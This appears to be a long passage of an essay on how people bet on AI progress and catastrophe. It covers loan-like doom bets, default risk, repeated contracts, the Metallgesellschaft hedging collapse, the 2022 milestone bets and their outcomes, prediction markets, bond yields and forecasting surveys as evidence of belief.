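The two formulas have the same form, so a deal is possible only if the believer's credence in catastrophe is higher than the sceptic's estimate of the chance of default. If the sceptic puts that chance at 20%, a wide range of terms would suit both sides when the believer's credence is 50%, but no terms would when it is 15%.

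The sceptic can accept a higher risk of default when the wait is short. If Caplan could earn 5% a year after inflation elsewhere, his 2017 bet would be worthwhile only if Yudkowsky was at least 94% likely to pay. For his shorter 2026 bet with Colbourn, a 61% chance of repayment would be enough.

Some believers want to repay less than double. One critic of Grilo's 2025 offer, who thought superintelligent AI would probably be bad news, suggested that Grilo pay $10,000 in advance and get back more if the critic was still alive in January 2029. The critic wouldn't agree to repay $20,000, but would start to consider $15,000. At 5% a year over four years, repaying double makes sense for someone who puts the probability of catastrophe above 39%, and repaying one and a half times the advance makes sense above 19%. But someone who dislikes the risk of a large debt might refuse even at a much higher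 probability.

### Ordinary loans and unsecured strangers

When Caplan announced his first bet, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Caplan partly agreed, describing it as mainly a bet that inflation-adjusted interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 would double by 2030.

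The bet is a bad deal for a believer who can borrow more cheaply, as several people pointed out in comments on the offer by Barnett and Besiroglu. Someone told Colbourn that he could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 four years later. That is about 11% a year, whereas the bet costs him 21% a year plus inflation. Colbourn replied that banks had turned him down because his income was small and irregular. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency, but a sharp fall in its price could force him to sell. Unlike most loans, which require monthly payments, a bet also requires no payments until the end.

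Caplan says he has never met anyone who fears AI and claims to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their final years, and he thinks people who took the danger seriously obviously would. That follows for someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe and wants to spend the money on themselves. It is much less obvious for someone who puts the chance at 50%, and so has an even chance of surviving and owing the debt, or for someone whose main aim is to prevent the catastrophe.

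Below Caplan's announcement, Yudkowsky explained that his bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view. He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and had jokingly proposed using Caplan's luck to save the world.

The harder problem is getting the money back. One sceptic put the chance of AGI within seven years far below 0.1% but still refused to make such bets with strangers abroad, because with no way to force repayment, the money would in effect be a gift. A reader of Caplan's first announcement suggested that Yudkowsky's reliability as a borrower might depend on how strongly he believed in the danger. People convinced that the world is about to end gain the most from payment in advance, but they may also be the riskiest borrowers, because they have little reason to save for the repayment or to protect their reputation for the years after it.

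Colbourn rejected this reasoning. He put the chance of doom at perhaps 60% and said he valued his reputation more than the sums he was betting. He expected his investments to more than double if the world survived, but they included start-ups and cryptocurrency, so his ability to pay depended partly on how those did.

Requiring the believer to set aside the repayment would prevent default but remove their reason to bet. A believer who receives $10,000 and has to lock up $20,000 until the deadline has $10,000 less to spend in the meantime, and would do better to refuse the bet. Collateral helps only if the believer can keep using it, as with a house. Colbourn considered offering his house, and somebody was willing to bet up to $10,000 on those terms, but he had heard that such a contract probably wouldn't be enforceable. The alternative was an automated contract backed by cryptocurrency worth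 far more than the debt, in case the cryptocurrency's price collapsed.

### What interim payments do to the debt

Besiroglu's repeated contracts can also limit losses from default, because the loser pays part of the debt before the end. In the earlier $1,000 bet at even odds, the sceptic pays $50 in year 5 and $200 in year 10 as the two reports rise. If the claim then comes true, the sceptic owes another $250 instead of $500. A 20% chance of default at that point costs the believer $50 on average instead of $100. A believer who can't collect the $50 in year 5 also learns not to rely on the sceptic for the rest.

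The protection is weaker against a surprise. If the sceptic still reports 30% just before a breakthrough, the sceptic has paid only the first $50 and owes the other $450 all at once.

Early payments can also increase the final debt. If the claim turns out false in year 12, the believer has to return the $250 and pay the original $500, and so owes the sceptic $750. A believer who expects AGI to make money almost useless may already have spent the early payments. In that case, the sceptic has in effect paid in advance without the premium that Caplan and Grilo asked for.

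Putting the stakes in escrow would remove that risk, but it would prevent early payouts. When the two renew the contract at a price of $0.55, the believer can lose $550 and the sceptic $450, so the believer's required stake rises by $50 and the sceptic's falls by $50. The sceptic's $50 payment stays in the account as part of the believer's stake. The same happens to the $200 in year 10. As long as they renew the whole contract with full stakes, neither can spend any money from the bet until it ends.

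The bettors could compromise by depositing only enough to cover a likely change in price before the next review, as futures traders do. Futures exchanges can keep these deposits small because they settle every day, but credences about AI can change a lot in two years. A $200 deposit on a $1,000 contract covers a change of 20 points, which is less than half of the $450 owed if the price goes from 55% to certainty.

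### The cost of each round

Repeated contracts take more work than a single bet because both people must update their knowledge, report a credence and settle what they owe at each review. For small bets, this work can easily cost more than earlier payment is worth. The bettor described earlier is 65% confident in an even $500 bet and has a discount rate of 15%. Being paid after two years instead of eight adds at most $64 to the bet's present value, and only if the opponent has come to agree by the first review. Three two-hour reviews cost about $106 in present value if the bettor values the time at $30 an hour. With a $5,000 stake, the benefit could reach $640, while the reviews would take no longer.

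The intermediary has to stay available, remain acceptable to both sides and keep each report secret until both have arrived. An eight-year bet with two-year contracts needs the same person at all three renewals, or a way to choose a replacement, as Kurzweil's rules provide.

A bettor who has just paid $200 may also refuse to renew, because they are short of money, are tired of the arrangement or no longer trust the other side. Even if the contract obliges them to continue, the opponent can do little except complain publicly when no stakes are in escrow. If the sceptic refuses to renew in year 5, the believer keeps $50 and loses a position with an expected profit of $250. If the sceptic refuses in year 10, when the two are only ten points apart, the believer loses an expected $50. A refusal therefore does the most damage when the disagreement is large, which is also when the bet is most informative.

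Even someone who is right about the claim may have trouble paying for all the rounds. In the running example, a sceptic has to find $250 before being proved right. A sceptic who can't has to settle early, and gets nothing back when the claim turns out false.

### Metallgesellschaft

The German industrial group Metallgesellschaft ran into this problem in 1993. Its American oil subsidiary, MGRM, had promised to supply customers with petrol and heating oil at fixed prices for up to ten years. By December these promises covered about 160 million barrels. To protect itself against rising prices, MGRM bought an equal quantity of oil through short-term contracts, mainly futures and swaps, and replaced them as they expired.

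Oil prices then fell. This made the promises to customers more valuable, because MGRM could buy oil cheaply and deliver it at the agreed prices. But most of that profit was years away, and the losses on the futures were due immediately. At 160 million barrels, each $1 fall in the price per barrel meant paying out about $160 million. Mann (1997) describes how the resulting cash shortage led MGRM to close most of its delivery programmes in January 1994 to avoid bankruptcy. Digenan, Felson and colleagues, in *Metallgesellschaft AG*, put the group's losses at about $1.5 billion and attribute them mainly to cash-flow problems.

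Renewing the contracts also became expensive. While oil for immediate delivery cost more than oil for later delivery, MGRM could profit by replacing each expiring contract with a cheaper one. But its purchases were so large that other traders could predict them, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Re-examining the Metallgesellschaft affair and its implication for oil traders*. These traders bought ahead of MGRM, which helped push the price of later contracts above that of expiring ones, and each renewal then lost money. A bettor who has promised to accept follow-up bets is also predictable, and an opponent who knows about the promise can choose their own report accordingly.

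Economists disagree about whether the plan would have worked if the company had found the cash. Christopher Culp and Merton Miller defended it as basically sound, and blamed a supervisory board and banks that didn't understand it. Others calculated that matching its promises barrel for barrel increased MGRM's risk, and that it should have bought less than half as much oil through short-term contracts. Mann called the cause of the losses "highly controversial" and thought the size of the hedge and speculation on price differences explained only part of them.

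A sceptic who has paid out at two reviews and has to decide whether to go on would face the same uncertainty. The payments may be a temporary cost of being right early, or a sign that the opponent is right. The bettors could make the decision easier by capping each interim payment at an amount both can spare and carrying the rest forward. But the rest is then an unpaid debt, and the winner again has to trust the loser to pay it years later.

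## Short bets on AI milestones, and how the 2022 bets ended

Two people can avoid long debts and repeated renewals with a milestone bet, in which they bet on a specific AI result that they expect to be decided within a year or two, as a stand-in for the distant claim. This was Dagon's alternative to Besiroglu's procedure. The bet pays out on a public fact, so nobody has to report a belief, and the winner collects while money is still useful. But the winner may have been right about the milestone and still be wrong about the distant claim.

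### How closely a milestone has to track the claim

Let q be the probability of reaching the milestone if the distant claim is true, and r the probability if it is false. Suppose two people agree on q and r, but have credences of b and s in the claim. Their credences in the milestone then differ by

(b − s) × (q − r).

If q and r are equal, the two have nothing to bet on, however much they disagree about the claim.

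The earlier believer gives the claim an 80% chance of being true, and the sceptic gives it 30%. If AI is certain to reach the milestone when the claim is true and 64% likely to reach it otherwise, the believer should give the milestone a 93% chance and the sceptic 75%. (Someone with a 30% credence in dangerous AI needed that 64% to break even on the 3:1 offer.) Their disagreement shrinks from 50 percentage points to 18. At a price halfway between their estimates, each expects to make about 9 cents per dollar of payout, compared with 25 cents in a bet on the claim itself.

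If AI reaches the milestone, the believer's credence in the claim rises to 86% and the sceptic's to 40%. If it doesn't, both fall to zero. An easy milestone is therefore much more useful for refuting a claim of fast progress than for confirming one. For example, a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but few people now think general AI was close at the time.

The two may also disagree about q. One commenter on the 2022 offer expected progress to come in jumps, so that shortly before AGI a system might score 99%, 40%, 98% and 80% on four parts of the same test. Someone with that view could expect AGI soon and still bet against a milestone that requires high scores on every part.

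### Two takers and a surprise

Barnett and Besiroglu made two bets. Tomás B. took the 2026 version at $500 each, and Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 version, risking $1,500 against their $500. Another reader offered to take the 2030 version on the condition that a deliberate slowdown by the major labs would cancel the bet. Someone later asked whether OpenAI's months of testing GPT-4 before its release already counted as such a slowdown, and the reader wasn't sure.

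Within three months, Google researchers announced Minerva, a language model they had given extra training on technical material and tested without external tools (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*). It raised the best score on MATH from about 7% to 50%. Jacob Steinhardt, who had commissioned forecasts from professional forecasters, reports in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that they had expected about 13% by then.

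Barnett now gave himself about a 50% chance of winning the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. These are the break-even probabilities for his side, so he no longer expected to gain from either bet. Settling at his new figures under Besiroglu's formula would have required no payment from either side.

He attributed most of the change to the benchmark. He had relied on others' descriptions of MATH as difficult, but when he downloaded the problems, he found that many were simple calculations. The previous record came from a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A reader replied that much of the ability must already have existed in the models of April 2022. If so, the milestone partly tested how well the bettors knew existing systems.

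The same reader offered to replace MATH with something closer to what Barnett had meant, at the same odds. Barnett declined because he knew of no good substitute and didn't want to spend time looking for one. Milestone bets avoid the long wait, but each one still has to be worth the work of designing it.

Short questions help people correct their mistakes. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt found that his own forecasts from the previous summer, and those of the Metaculus crowd, had allowed for both results. Other forecasters still underestimated the MMLU score. In a separate tournament, superforecasters at first gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would be above 55% in 2024, and AI passed that level a year early.

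### How the bets were paid

The pressure on Barnett grew in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which averaged 86.4% on MMLU. A reader suggested that a planned British supercomputer costing £900 million might soon meet the spending milestone. Barnett answered that only spending on a single training run counted. He added that he was thinking of paying early because he didn't look forward to "years of people declaring victory early".

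He conceded on 16 March 2023. He didn't think he had lost yet, but he expected to, and thought any win would probably be on a technicality. He didn't ask Besiroglu to do the same. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. Helm-Burger confirmed that both men had paid him, and said he would spend the money on equipment for his AI safety research.

None of the seven milestones had clearly been met when Barnett conceded, so his payment worked like an interim settlement, based on his beliefs rather than the outcome. He paid thirteen months before the first review would have been due under two-year contracts, and Besiroglu conceded more than three months before that review.

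Conceding also paid the takers more than the formula would have. If everyone had put the takers' chances at 95% at a review, the formula would have given Helm-Burger $400 and Tomás B. $450, while a full concession was worth $500 to each. At 5% a year, each dollar that Barnett paid Helm-Burger in March 2023 would also grow to about $1.39 by January 2030.

Nobody seems to have used the two-year contracts. The announcement of the two bets gives a deadline and stakes for each, but neither it nor the later updates mention reviews. We therefore can't learn from these bets whether bettors would report honestly under the procedure, or whether they would keep renewing their contracts.

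The 2022 bets show that a public bet between people who care about their reputation can pay out years early without any special rules. But neither man had to concede, and one took nine months longer than the other to do so, despite having the same bets and the same public evidence. The sums were also small, and someone who stood to lose $50,000 might have waited for the deadline and argued over every definition.

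Helm-Burger accepted the early payment on the condition that he could reverse it if the world turned out "unexpectedly in our favor", by which he presumably meant that AI progress had slowed. Reversing it would have revived the bet, so he might have had to return the $500 and also pay his own $1,500. That promise also depended on honour, since nobody held any money to back it.

### Which milestones AI has met

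AI has clearly met two of the seven, which is enough for the takers to win both bets. The first was the MATH benchmark, on which OpenAI's o1 model scored 94.8%, according to the company's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024). The bet specified the whole benchmark, but o1's scores come from a 500-problem selection called MATH-500, according to *HARP* (2024), a paper about a harder set of problems. If the selection is representative, the margin of error is about two points, so o1 would almost certainly have passed 90% on the full set.

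The second was gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A version of Google's Gemini Deep Think achieved it in July 2025, 28 months after Barnett conceded and about five months before the first deadline. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that this model later scored 65.7% on an advanced set of proof problems, where no other company's model reached 25%. Commenters on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had argued about whether solving an earlier year's paper would count, but this became irrelevant when the model reached gold on the 2025 problems.

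The MMLU milestone, which required more than 80% on each of 57 subjects, is harder to judge because the test contains mistakes. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked 100 questions per subject. They found errors in 57 of the 100 virology questions, including 33 where the official answer was wrong. The best models of the time scored about 60% on virology, but around 90% on the questions without errors. A model that answered every virology question correctly would therefore score at most 67%. To pass 80%, a model would have to reproduce many of the wrong answers, which would suggest that it had seen the test in training, and the bet's rules excluded such results.

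The programming milestone has a different problem because labs switched to other tests. OpenAI reported o1's results on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, where it ranked above 89% of human competitors. Current models are far stronger and could almost certainly pass 80% on APPS, but a taker would still need a published score.

The training milestone could be met by a run that used 10^30 operations or cost $1 billion. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion rents 500 million chip-hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that comes to about 7 × 10^26 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^30, so a run would reach the dollar threshold first. That would take 100,000 chips about seven months. The largest labs can manage this in 2026, but they rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to estimate the cost of a run.

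| Milestone | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| MATH above 90% | Met in September 2024 |
| Olympiad gold medal | Met in July 2025 |
| MMLU above 80% in every subject | Errors in the test may make this impossible without cheating |
| APPS above 80% | Almost certainly within reach, but labs now use other tests |
| $1 billion training run | Probably met, but hard to prove |
| Dishwashing robot | No known report that meets the bet's terms |
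| Tesla's self-driving software | No known report that meets the bet's terms |

Barnett had foreseen some of this. In the comments on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he wrote that he would probably lose unless something odd happened, such as people no longer publishing results on the benchmarks. In early 2025 the market's traders still gave him and Besiroglu an 8% chance of winning the 2026 bet. The market had 17 traders and used play money, but 8% was a reasonable estimate for a bet that still needed one more result.

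### Why Barnett thought he had chosen badly

In a retrospective written shortly before he conceded in March 2023, Barnett went through the milestones one by one and stood by only the robot:

- Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and the trend pointed to more than 90% within a few years.
- The computing used in the largest training runs had been doubling every six months. If that continued for another three and a half years, he would easily lose the spending milestone.
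- He estimated that about 80% of the MATH problems needed little mathematical insight.
- Programs could pass the APPS tests without being correct.
- An Olympiad gold medal might be easier than he had been told.
- Most human drivers cover far more than 100,000 miles in their lives, so the Tesla threshold was lower than the human-level driving he had in mind.

A reader objected that he was now being too harsh about MMLU, since ordinary people score only about 35% on it.

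The structure of the bet also favoured the takers, who needed only two of the seven milestones. If each milestone had an independent 30% chance, the chance of at least two would be 67%. A person could doubt every milestone and still expect to lose when betting against the takers, but few people would work this out before agreeing to even odds. The milestones aren't independent, because general progress in AI helps with most of them, and this brings the figure down.

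By then Barnett had also changed his mind about the distant question. One reader argued that he should go further and accept the original claim that dangerous AI would arrive within three to seven years. Barnett replied that it depended on what one meant by AGI. Over two years, his median date for AI that does very well in college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median date for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047.

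Barnett's *Updating my AI timelines* (2022) defines this transformation as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, or something equally significant. He allowed for regulatory delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that the whole approach was wrong. He also thought AI could become dangerous well before it had such an effect on growth. Even after losing on benchmarks, he could disagree with the takers about the economy without contradicting himself, because he had never thought r, the chance of reaching the milestones without a transformation, was low.

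Events since then support the distinction. Models have passed the academic tests by a wide margin, but world output is growing far more slowly than 30% a year. The 2022 bets settled who was right about the milestones, but not whether such progress leads to explosive growth, which is much the same question that MacAskill, Moll and others have bet on.

### Later milestone bets

Barnett has also bet on the optimistic side. After ChatGPT received a D on Bryan Caplan's labour economics midterm, Caplan bet against Barnett, in *AI Bet!*, on whether an AI would do well on six of his exams by January 2029. Since one person can take opposite sides in different milestone bets, it is hard to infer a general view of AI from either bet.

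In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage tried to choose milestones closer to general intelligence. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. Harder milestones make the result more informative about long-term AI progress, but they are also harder to define, so Marcus and Brundage rely on a panel of judges.

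Judges can also cause surprises. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a bet on whether AI could draw at least three of five detailed scenes. In January 2024 the judge accepted two. He rejected a picture of a llama because it had no bell on its tail. Traders had put the chance of success that year at 62%, and some were furious. The price was a forecast of the judge's strictness as well as of progress in image generation.

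### A new market every month

The prediction market Polymarket offers even shorter bets. Every month, traders can bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of the month. Polymarket settles these bets using Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called LMArena, where users see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Users had cast more than 3.5 million votes by September 2025, according to Contrary Research.

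These markets attract far more money than private bets do. Traders exchanged $293,000 on *Will Mistral have the best AI model at the end of November* (2025), which covered only one company, and $1.56 million on *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by June 30* (2025), which ran for about six months. Traders seem less interested when the answer is further away. By June 2026, they had exchanged only $11,618 on Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, with Anthropic at 67%, Google at 15% and OpenAI at 11%. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because most trading often happens near the end of a contract. In late July, traders exchanged about $1,000 in a day on Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December*, which was priced at 3 cents.

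Which company has the "best" model depends on each market's rules. In November 2025 the winner was the company with the highest score. In June 2026 it was the one with the highest rank, according to Orrery's *Which company has best AI model end of June?*. Both markets used scores without "style control", an adjustment for things like the length and formatting of answers. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of June?* describes a parallel market that used the adjustment, so two contracts about the same day could have different winners. In the end-of-2026 market, if two companies are still tied after the other tests, Polymarket picks the first alphabetically.

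Someone who bets every month gets the frequent feedback that long bets lack. Over ten years they could make 120 even-odds bets. If the results were independent, a person with no skill would win 72 or more only about 2% of the time, so a record that good would be fairly strong evidence of ability. But the same company can lead for several months in a row, so the results aren't independent and the record is less informative.

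The larger problem is that the ability consists of predicting release dates, voters' tastes and how companies respond to each other. The leaderboard compares models with each other, so some company comes first whether AI has improved enormously or not at all. A believer and a sceptic about AGI by 2036 therefore have little reason to disagree about who will lead in June, which makes q and r nearly equal in the earlier formula. The lead can change quickly enough that some businesses avoid long commitments to one model, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), but these changes don't measure how fast the whole field is moving.

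A series of short bets would be more informative about a ten-year question if every bet measured AI against the same standard. Steinhardt did this when he commissioned forecasts of the best MATH and MMLU scores on 30 June in each of four years. But by September 2024, before the last of those dates, OpenAI considered MATH too easy to distinguish between the best models. Two people who wanted to keep betting for ten years would have to keep agreeing on new tests, and judge each time how closely the test tracks the claim they actually disagree about.

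## Investments, interest rates and unpaid forecasts as evidence of belief

People can act on a view about AI without finding someone to bet against or agreeing on how to settle the bet. They can buy shares in AI companies, lend or borrow in the bond market, or publish a forecast. Economists and forecasters try to infer people's beliefs from these choices.

### Shares as bets on AI

Shares avoid most of the disadvantage of a long wait, because an investor can sell on any trading day and the money can earn a return in the meantime. But a share pays out on a company's profits, which depend on much more than AI progress.

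Suppose a share in a chip company costs $100. The company has revenue of $10 per share and keeps 40% of it as profit, so investors are paying 25 times its $4 profit. One investor buys a share, expecting AI to triple the company's revenue within five years, and it does. But competition from new rivals cuts the profit margin to 15%, which leaves a profit of $4.50 per share. Interest rates have also risen, so investors will pay only 18 times profit, and the share is now worth $81. The investor was right about AI but lost 19%, while $100 invested at 5% a year would have grown to about $128.

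Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) give further reasons not to infer AI timelines from share prices in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. Shares become worthless if AI kills everyone. If AI goes well, a government may nationalise the company that built it, or the company may have promised to give away its largest profits. The company may also be unlisted, so an investor who expects it to succeed can't buy its shares on a stock exchange.

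A high price for AI shares may reflect investors' fear of AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper written mostly by AI agents under Chen's direction, models investors who buy AI shares as protection in case AI displaces them. Like Remmelt, who bet on a crash partly as a hedge, these investors will pay more than the expected profits justify.

Company spending is another possible sign of belief. The five largest US technology firms made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are about twice that. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. In their model, the planned spending makes sense if a boom raises productivity in the AI sector by a factor of about 2.7. The stakes are much larger than in any private bet. However, a company might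 also build data centres because it fears losing customers to rivals, even if it thinks the industry is building too many.

### Why growth and extinction could both raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish prefer to look at long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after subtracting expected inflation. Their argument starts from a standard equation:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them a higher rate. σ measures how willing people are to consume more in some years and less in others. The smaller it is, the more growth raises the rate. ρ measures impatience, including the chance of not being alive to spend the money.

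With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. A 5% annual chance of human extinction would raise ρ, and therefore the real rate, by about 5 percentage points, because people would have less reason to save for a future they might not see. Investors who expect abundance and investors who expect extinction should therefore both demand a higher rate, though they would disagree about what shares are worth.

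The equation also shows how faster growth could lower share prices. If dividends grow at the same rate as the economy, a share is worth its next dividend divided by r − g. With σ at 0.5 and ρ at 1%, growth of 2% gives a rate of 5% and a share price of about 33 times the dividend. Growth of 4% raises the rate to 9% and lowers the price to 20 times the dividend.

Chow and colleagues first published the argument in January 2023, when real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely over the term of those loans or markets were badly underestimating it. Rates have risen since. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the 30-year US real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He thought this was still too low for markets to be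 confidently forecasting 30% growth any time soon, but said an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect from interest rates.

### How much probability a bond yield can hide

The 31% rate assumes that everyone is certain of explosive growth. Suppose instead that investors see a probability P that abundance or extinction will make money worthless to them by the time a bond pays. If nothing else changes, this multiplies the bond's value by 1 − P. For a bond that makes a single payment after T years, the annual yield rises by about −ln(1 − P)/T.

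| Chance that money is worthless when the bond pays | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23.0 points | 7.7 points |

Long-term yields can therefore be consistent with a substantial chance of such an outcome or with none. A 30-year rate of 2.75% could imply a 31% chance within 30 years to someone who thinks the rate would be 1.5% without AI, but no chance to someone who thinks it would be 2.75% anyway. Ten-year yields are a better test of short timelines. If the equation is right, the US 10-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 is very hard to reconcile with a 50% chance within ten years.

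A believer who disagrees with the market can borrow long-term bonds, sell them and hope to buy them back for less. If the 30-year real yield rose from 2.75% to 4.75%, a bond with a single payment in 30 years would lose about 44% of its value. The believer could collect a profit from the fall before AI made money useless, but only if other investors changed their minds in time. Yields could also rise for unrelated reasons, such as more government borrowing, and believers would profit even if they were wrong about AI.

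### Evidence and exceptions

To test whether expected growth raises interest rates, Chow and colleagues combined bond yields with professional forecasts from 89 countries. When forecasters expected 1 percentage point more growth over ten years, real rates were 0.2 to 1 point higher, with an average of about half a point. At that average, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% would raise rates by about 15 points, roughly half the increase in the simple example.

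The relationship was statistically clear, but it explained at most 27% of the variation in rates, and less than 10% in most of the tests. To limit noise, the analysis also excluded cases where the growth forecast moved by more than half a point between surveys, so applying the result to a jump of 28 points relies on a very large extrapolation.

Studies have found that people invest less in the future when they expect to die sooner. In Malawi, savings and education spending rose after a new AIDS treatment became available. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies concern people facing their own early death, whereas extinction would also remove the children and causes they might otherwise save for.

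Growth raises interest rates only if it makes an extra dollar less valuable, and it might not. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI keeps inventing goods that people badly want, such as treatments for ageing, an extra dollar could stay valuable however rich they become. The same is true if people mainly care about having more than their neighbours. Neither exception affects the argument about extinction.

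Uncertainty can also lower rates, because people save more when they might end up poor. If growth varies randomly around its average, the equation gains a third term:

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

Var is the variance of growth. With σ at 0.5 and ρ at 1%, certain growth of 2% gives a rate of 5%. If investors expect 5% growth with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the rate is 3%. News that AI will make people richer on average could therefore lower rates if it also makes the future much less predictable.

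### What bond yields did when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined how bond yields changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later, whereas the simple argument predicts that they would rise.

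Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by how the Metaculus forecast for general AI moved at the time. The falls came mostly around the 17 releases where the forecast date moved earlier, with no clear change around the other 13. This suggests that bond investors were responding to news about AI, though 30 dates is a small sample and the result is weaker under some of the statistical tests. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price showed no clear pattern around either group.

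In the simplest version of the theory, the average release lowered investors' forecasts of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by about 0.1 points. If these effects added up over 30 releases, investors would have cut their growth forecasts by about 1.5 points, or their estimate of the yearly chance by about 3 points. It is hard to believe that they became so much more pessimistic about growth while AI was advancing faster than most forecasters expected.

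Another explanation for the falls is that AI may make the economy richer but leave many bondholders worse off, so that they save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) includes the abstract of a paper by Maresca, in whose model the safe interest rate drops to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. But in his earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete for the wealth that will determine their share of AI's income, and one-year rates are 10–16% instead of about 3%. Whether AI raises or lowers interest rates seems to depend on who will receive the income from it, which nobody knows.

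Lustig, Kung and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth makes US government debt safer, because tax revenue rises with the economy while most spending hardly changes. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and lower yields by about 0.7 points. On an earlier list of 17 releases, the ten-year yield fell by 0.066 points over three days, which would correspond to only about 0.01 points of extra growth, a far more believable change in expectations. But Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on highly rated corporate bonds also fell and that the cost of insuring against a US government default changed little, so safer government debt is probably not the whole explanation.

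AI news doesn't seem to explain the longer rise in interest rates either. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, study the natural rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail without temporary shocks. Many estimates for the US have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. They added up the changes in four estimates over the three days around each major AI release and found total falls of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and Federal Reserve meetings for none of it. Three-day windows miss AI news that reaches investors at other times, and Andrews and Farboodi found that yields often began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Even so, if rates are higher because investors expect transformative AI, the falls around model releases need explaining.

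### Surveys and public forecasts

Survey respondents can state their beliefs about AI directly, without an opponent or a stake. They can also give a range of outcomes, such as the dates by which they think an event is 10%, 50% and 90% likely, whereas an accepted bet shows only whether someone's estimate is above or below one number. But respondents lose little by answering carelessly.

Scoring forecasts against the outcome encourages accuracy, but the penalty for small errors is very small. Under the Brier score, someone who believes 70% and reports 60% worsens their expected score by 0.1², or 0.01. If the organiser pays $100 for each point of improvement in the score, that error costs the forecaster $1 on average. A forecaster would spend an evening refining an estimate from 60% to 70% only if they enjoyed the work or cared about their reputation.

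The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel that asks AI experts, superforecasters and the public about AI. The writer Benjamin Todd joined it in August 2025. In October 2026, his *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts by him and others with what had happened.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
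| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

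Task length here means how long the task would take a skilled person. Todd had expected the FrontierMath score to reach 97% only in 2030, and he was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

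He blames two mistakes for many of his errors. He gave too much weight to the possibility that progress would return to its slower pre-2024 pace. He also didn't fully appreciate that when a score is doubling at a steady rate, going from 10% to 20% takes no longer than going from 2% to 4%.

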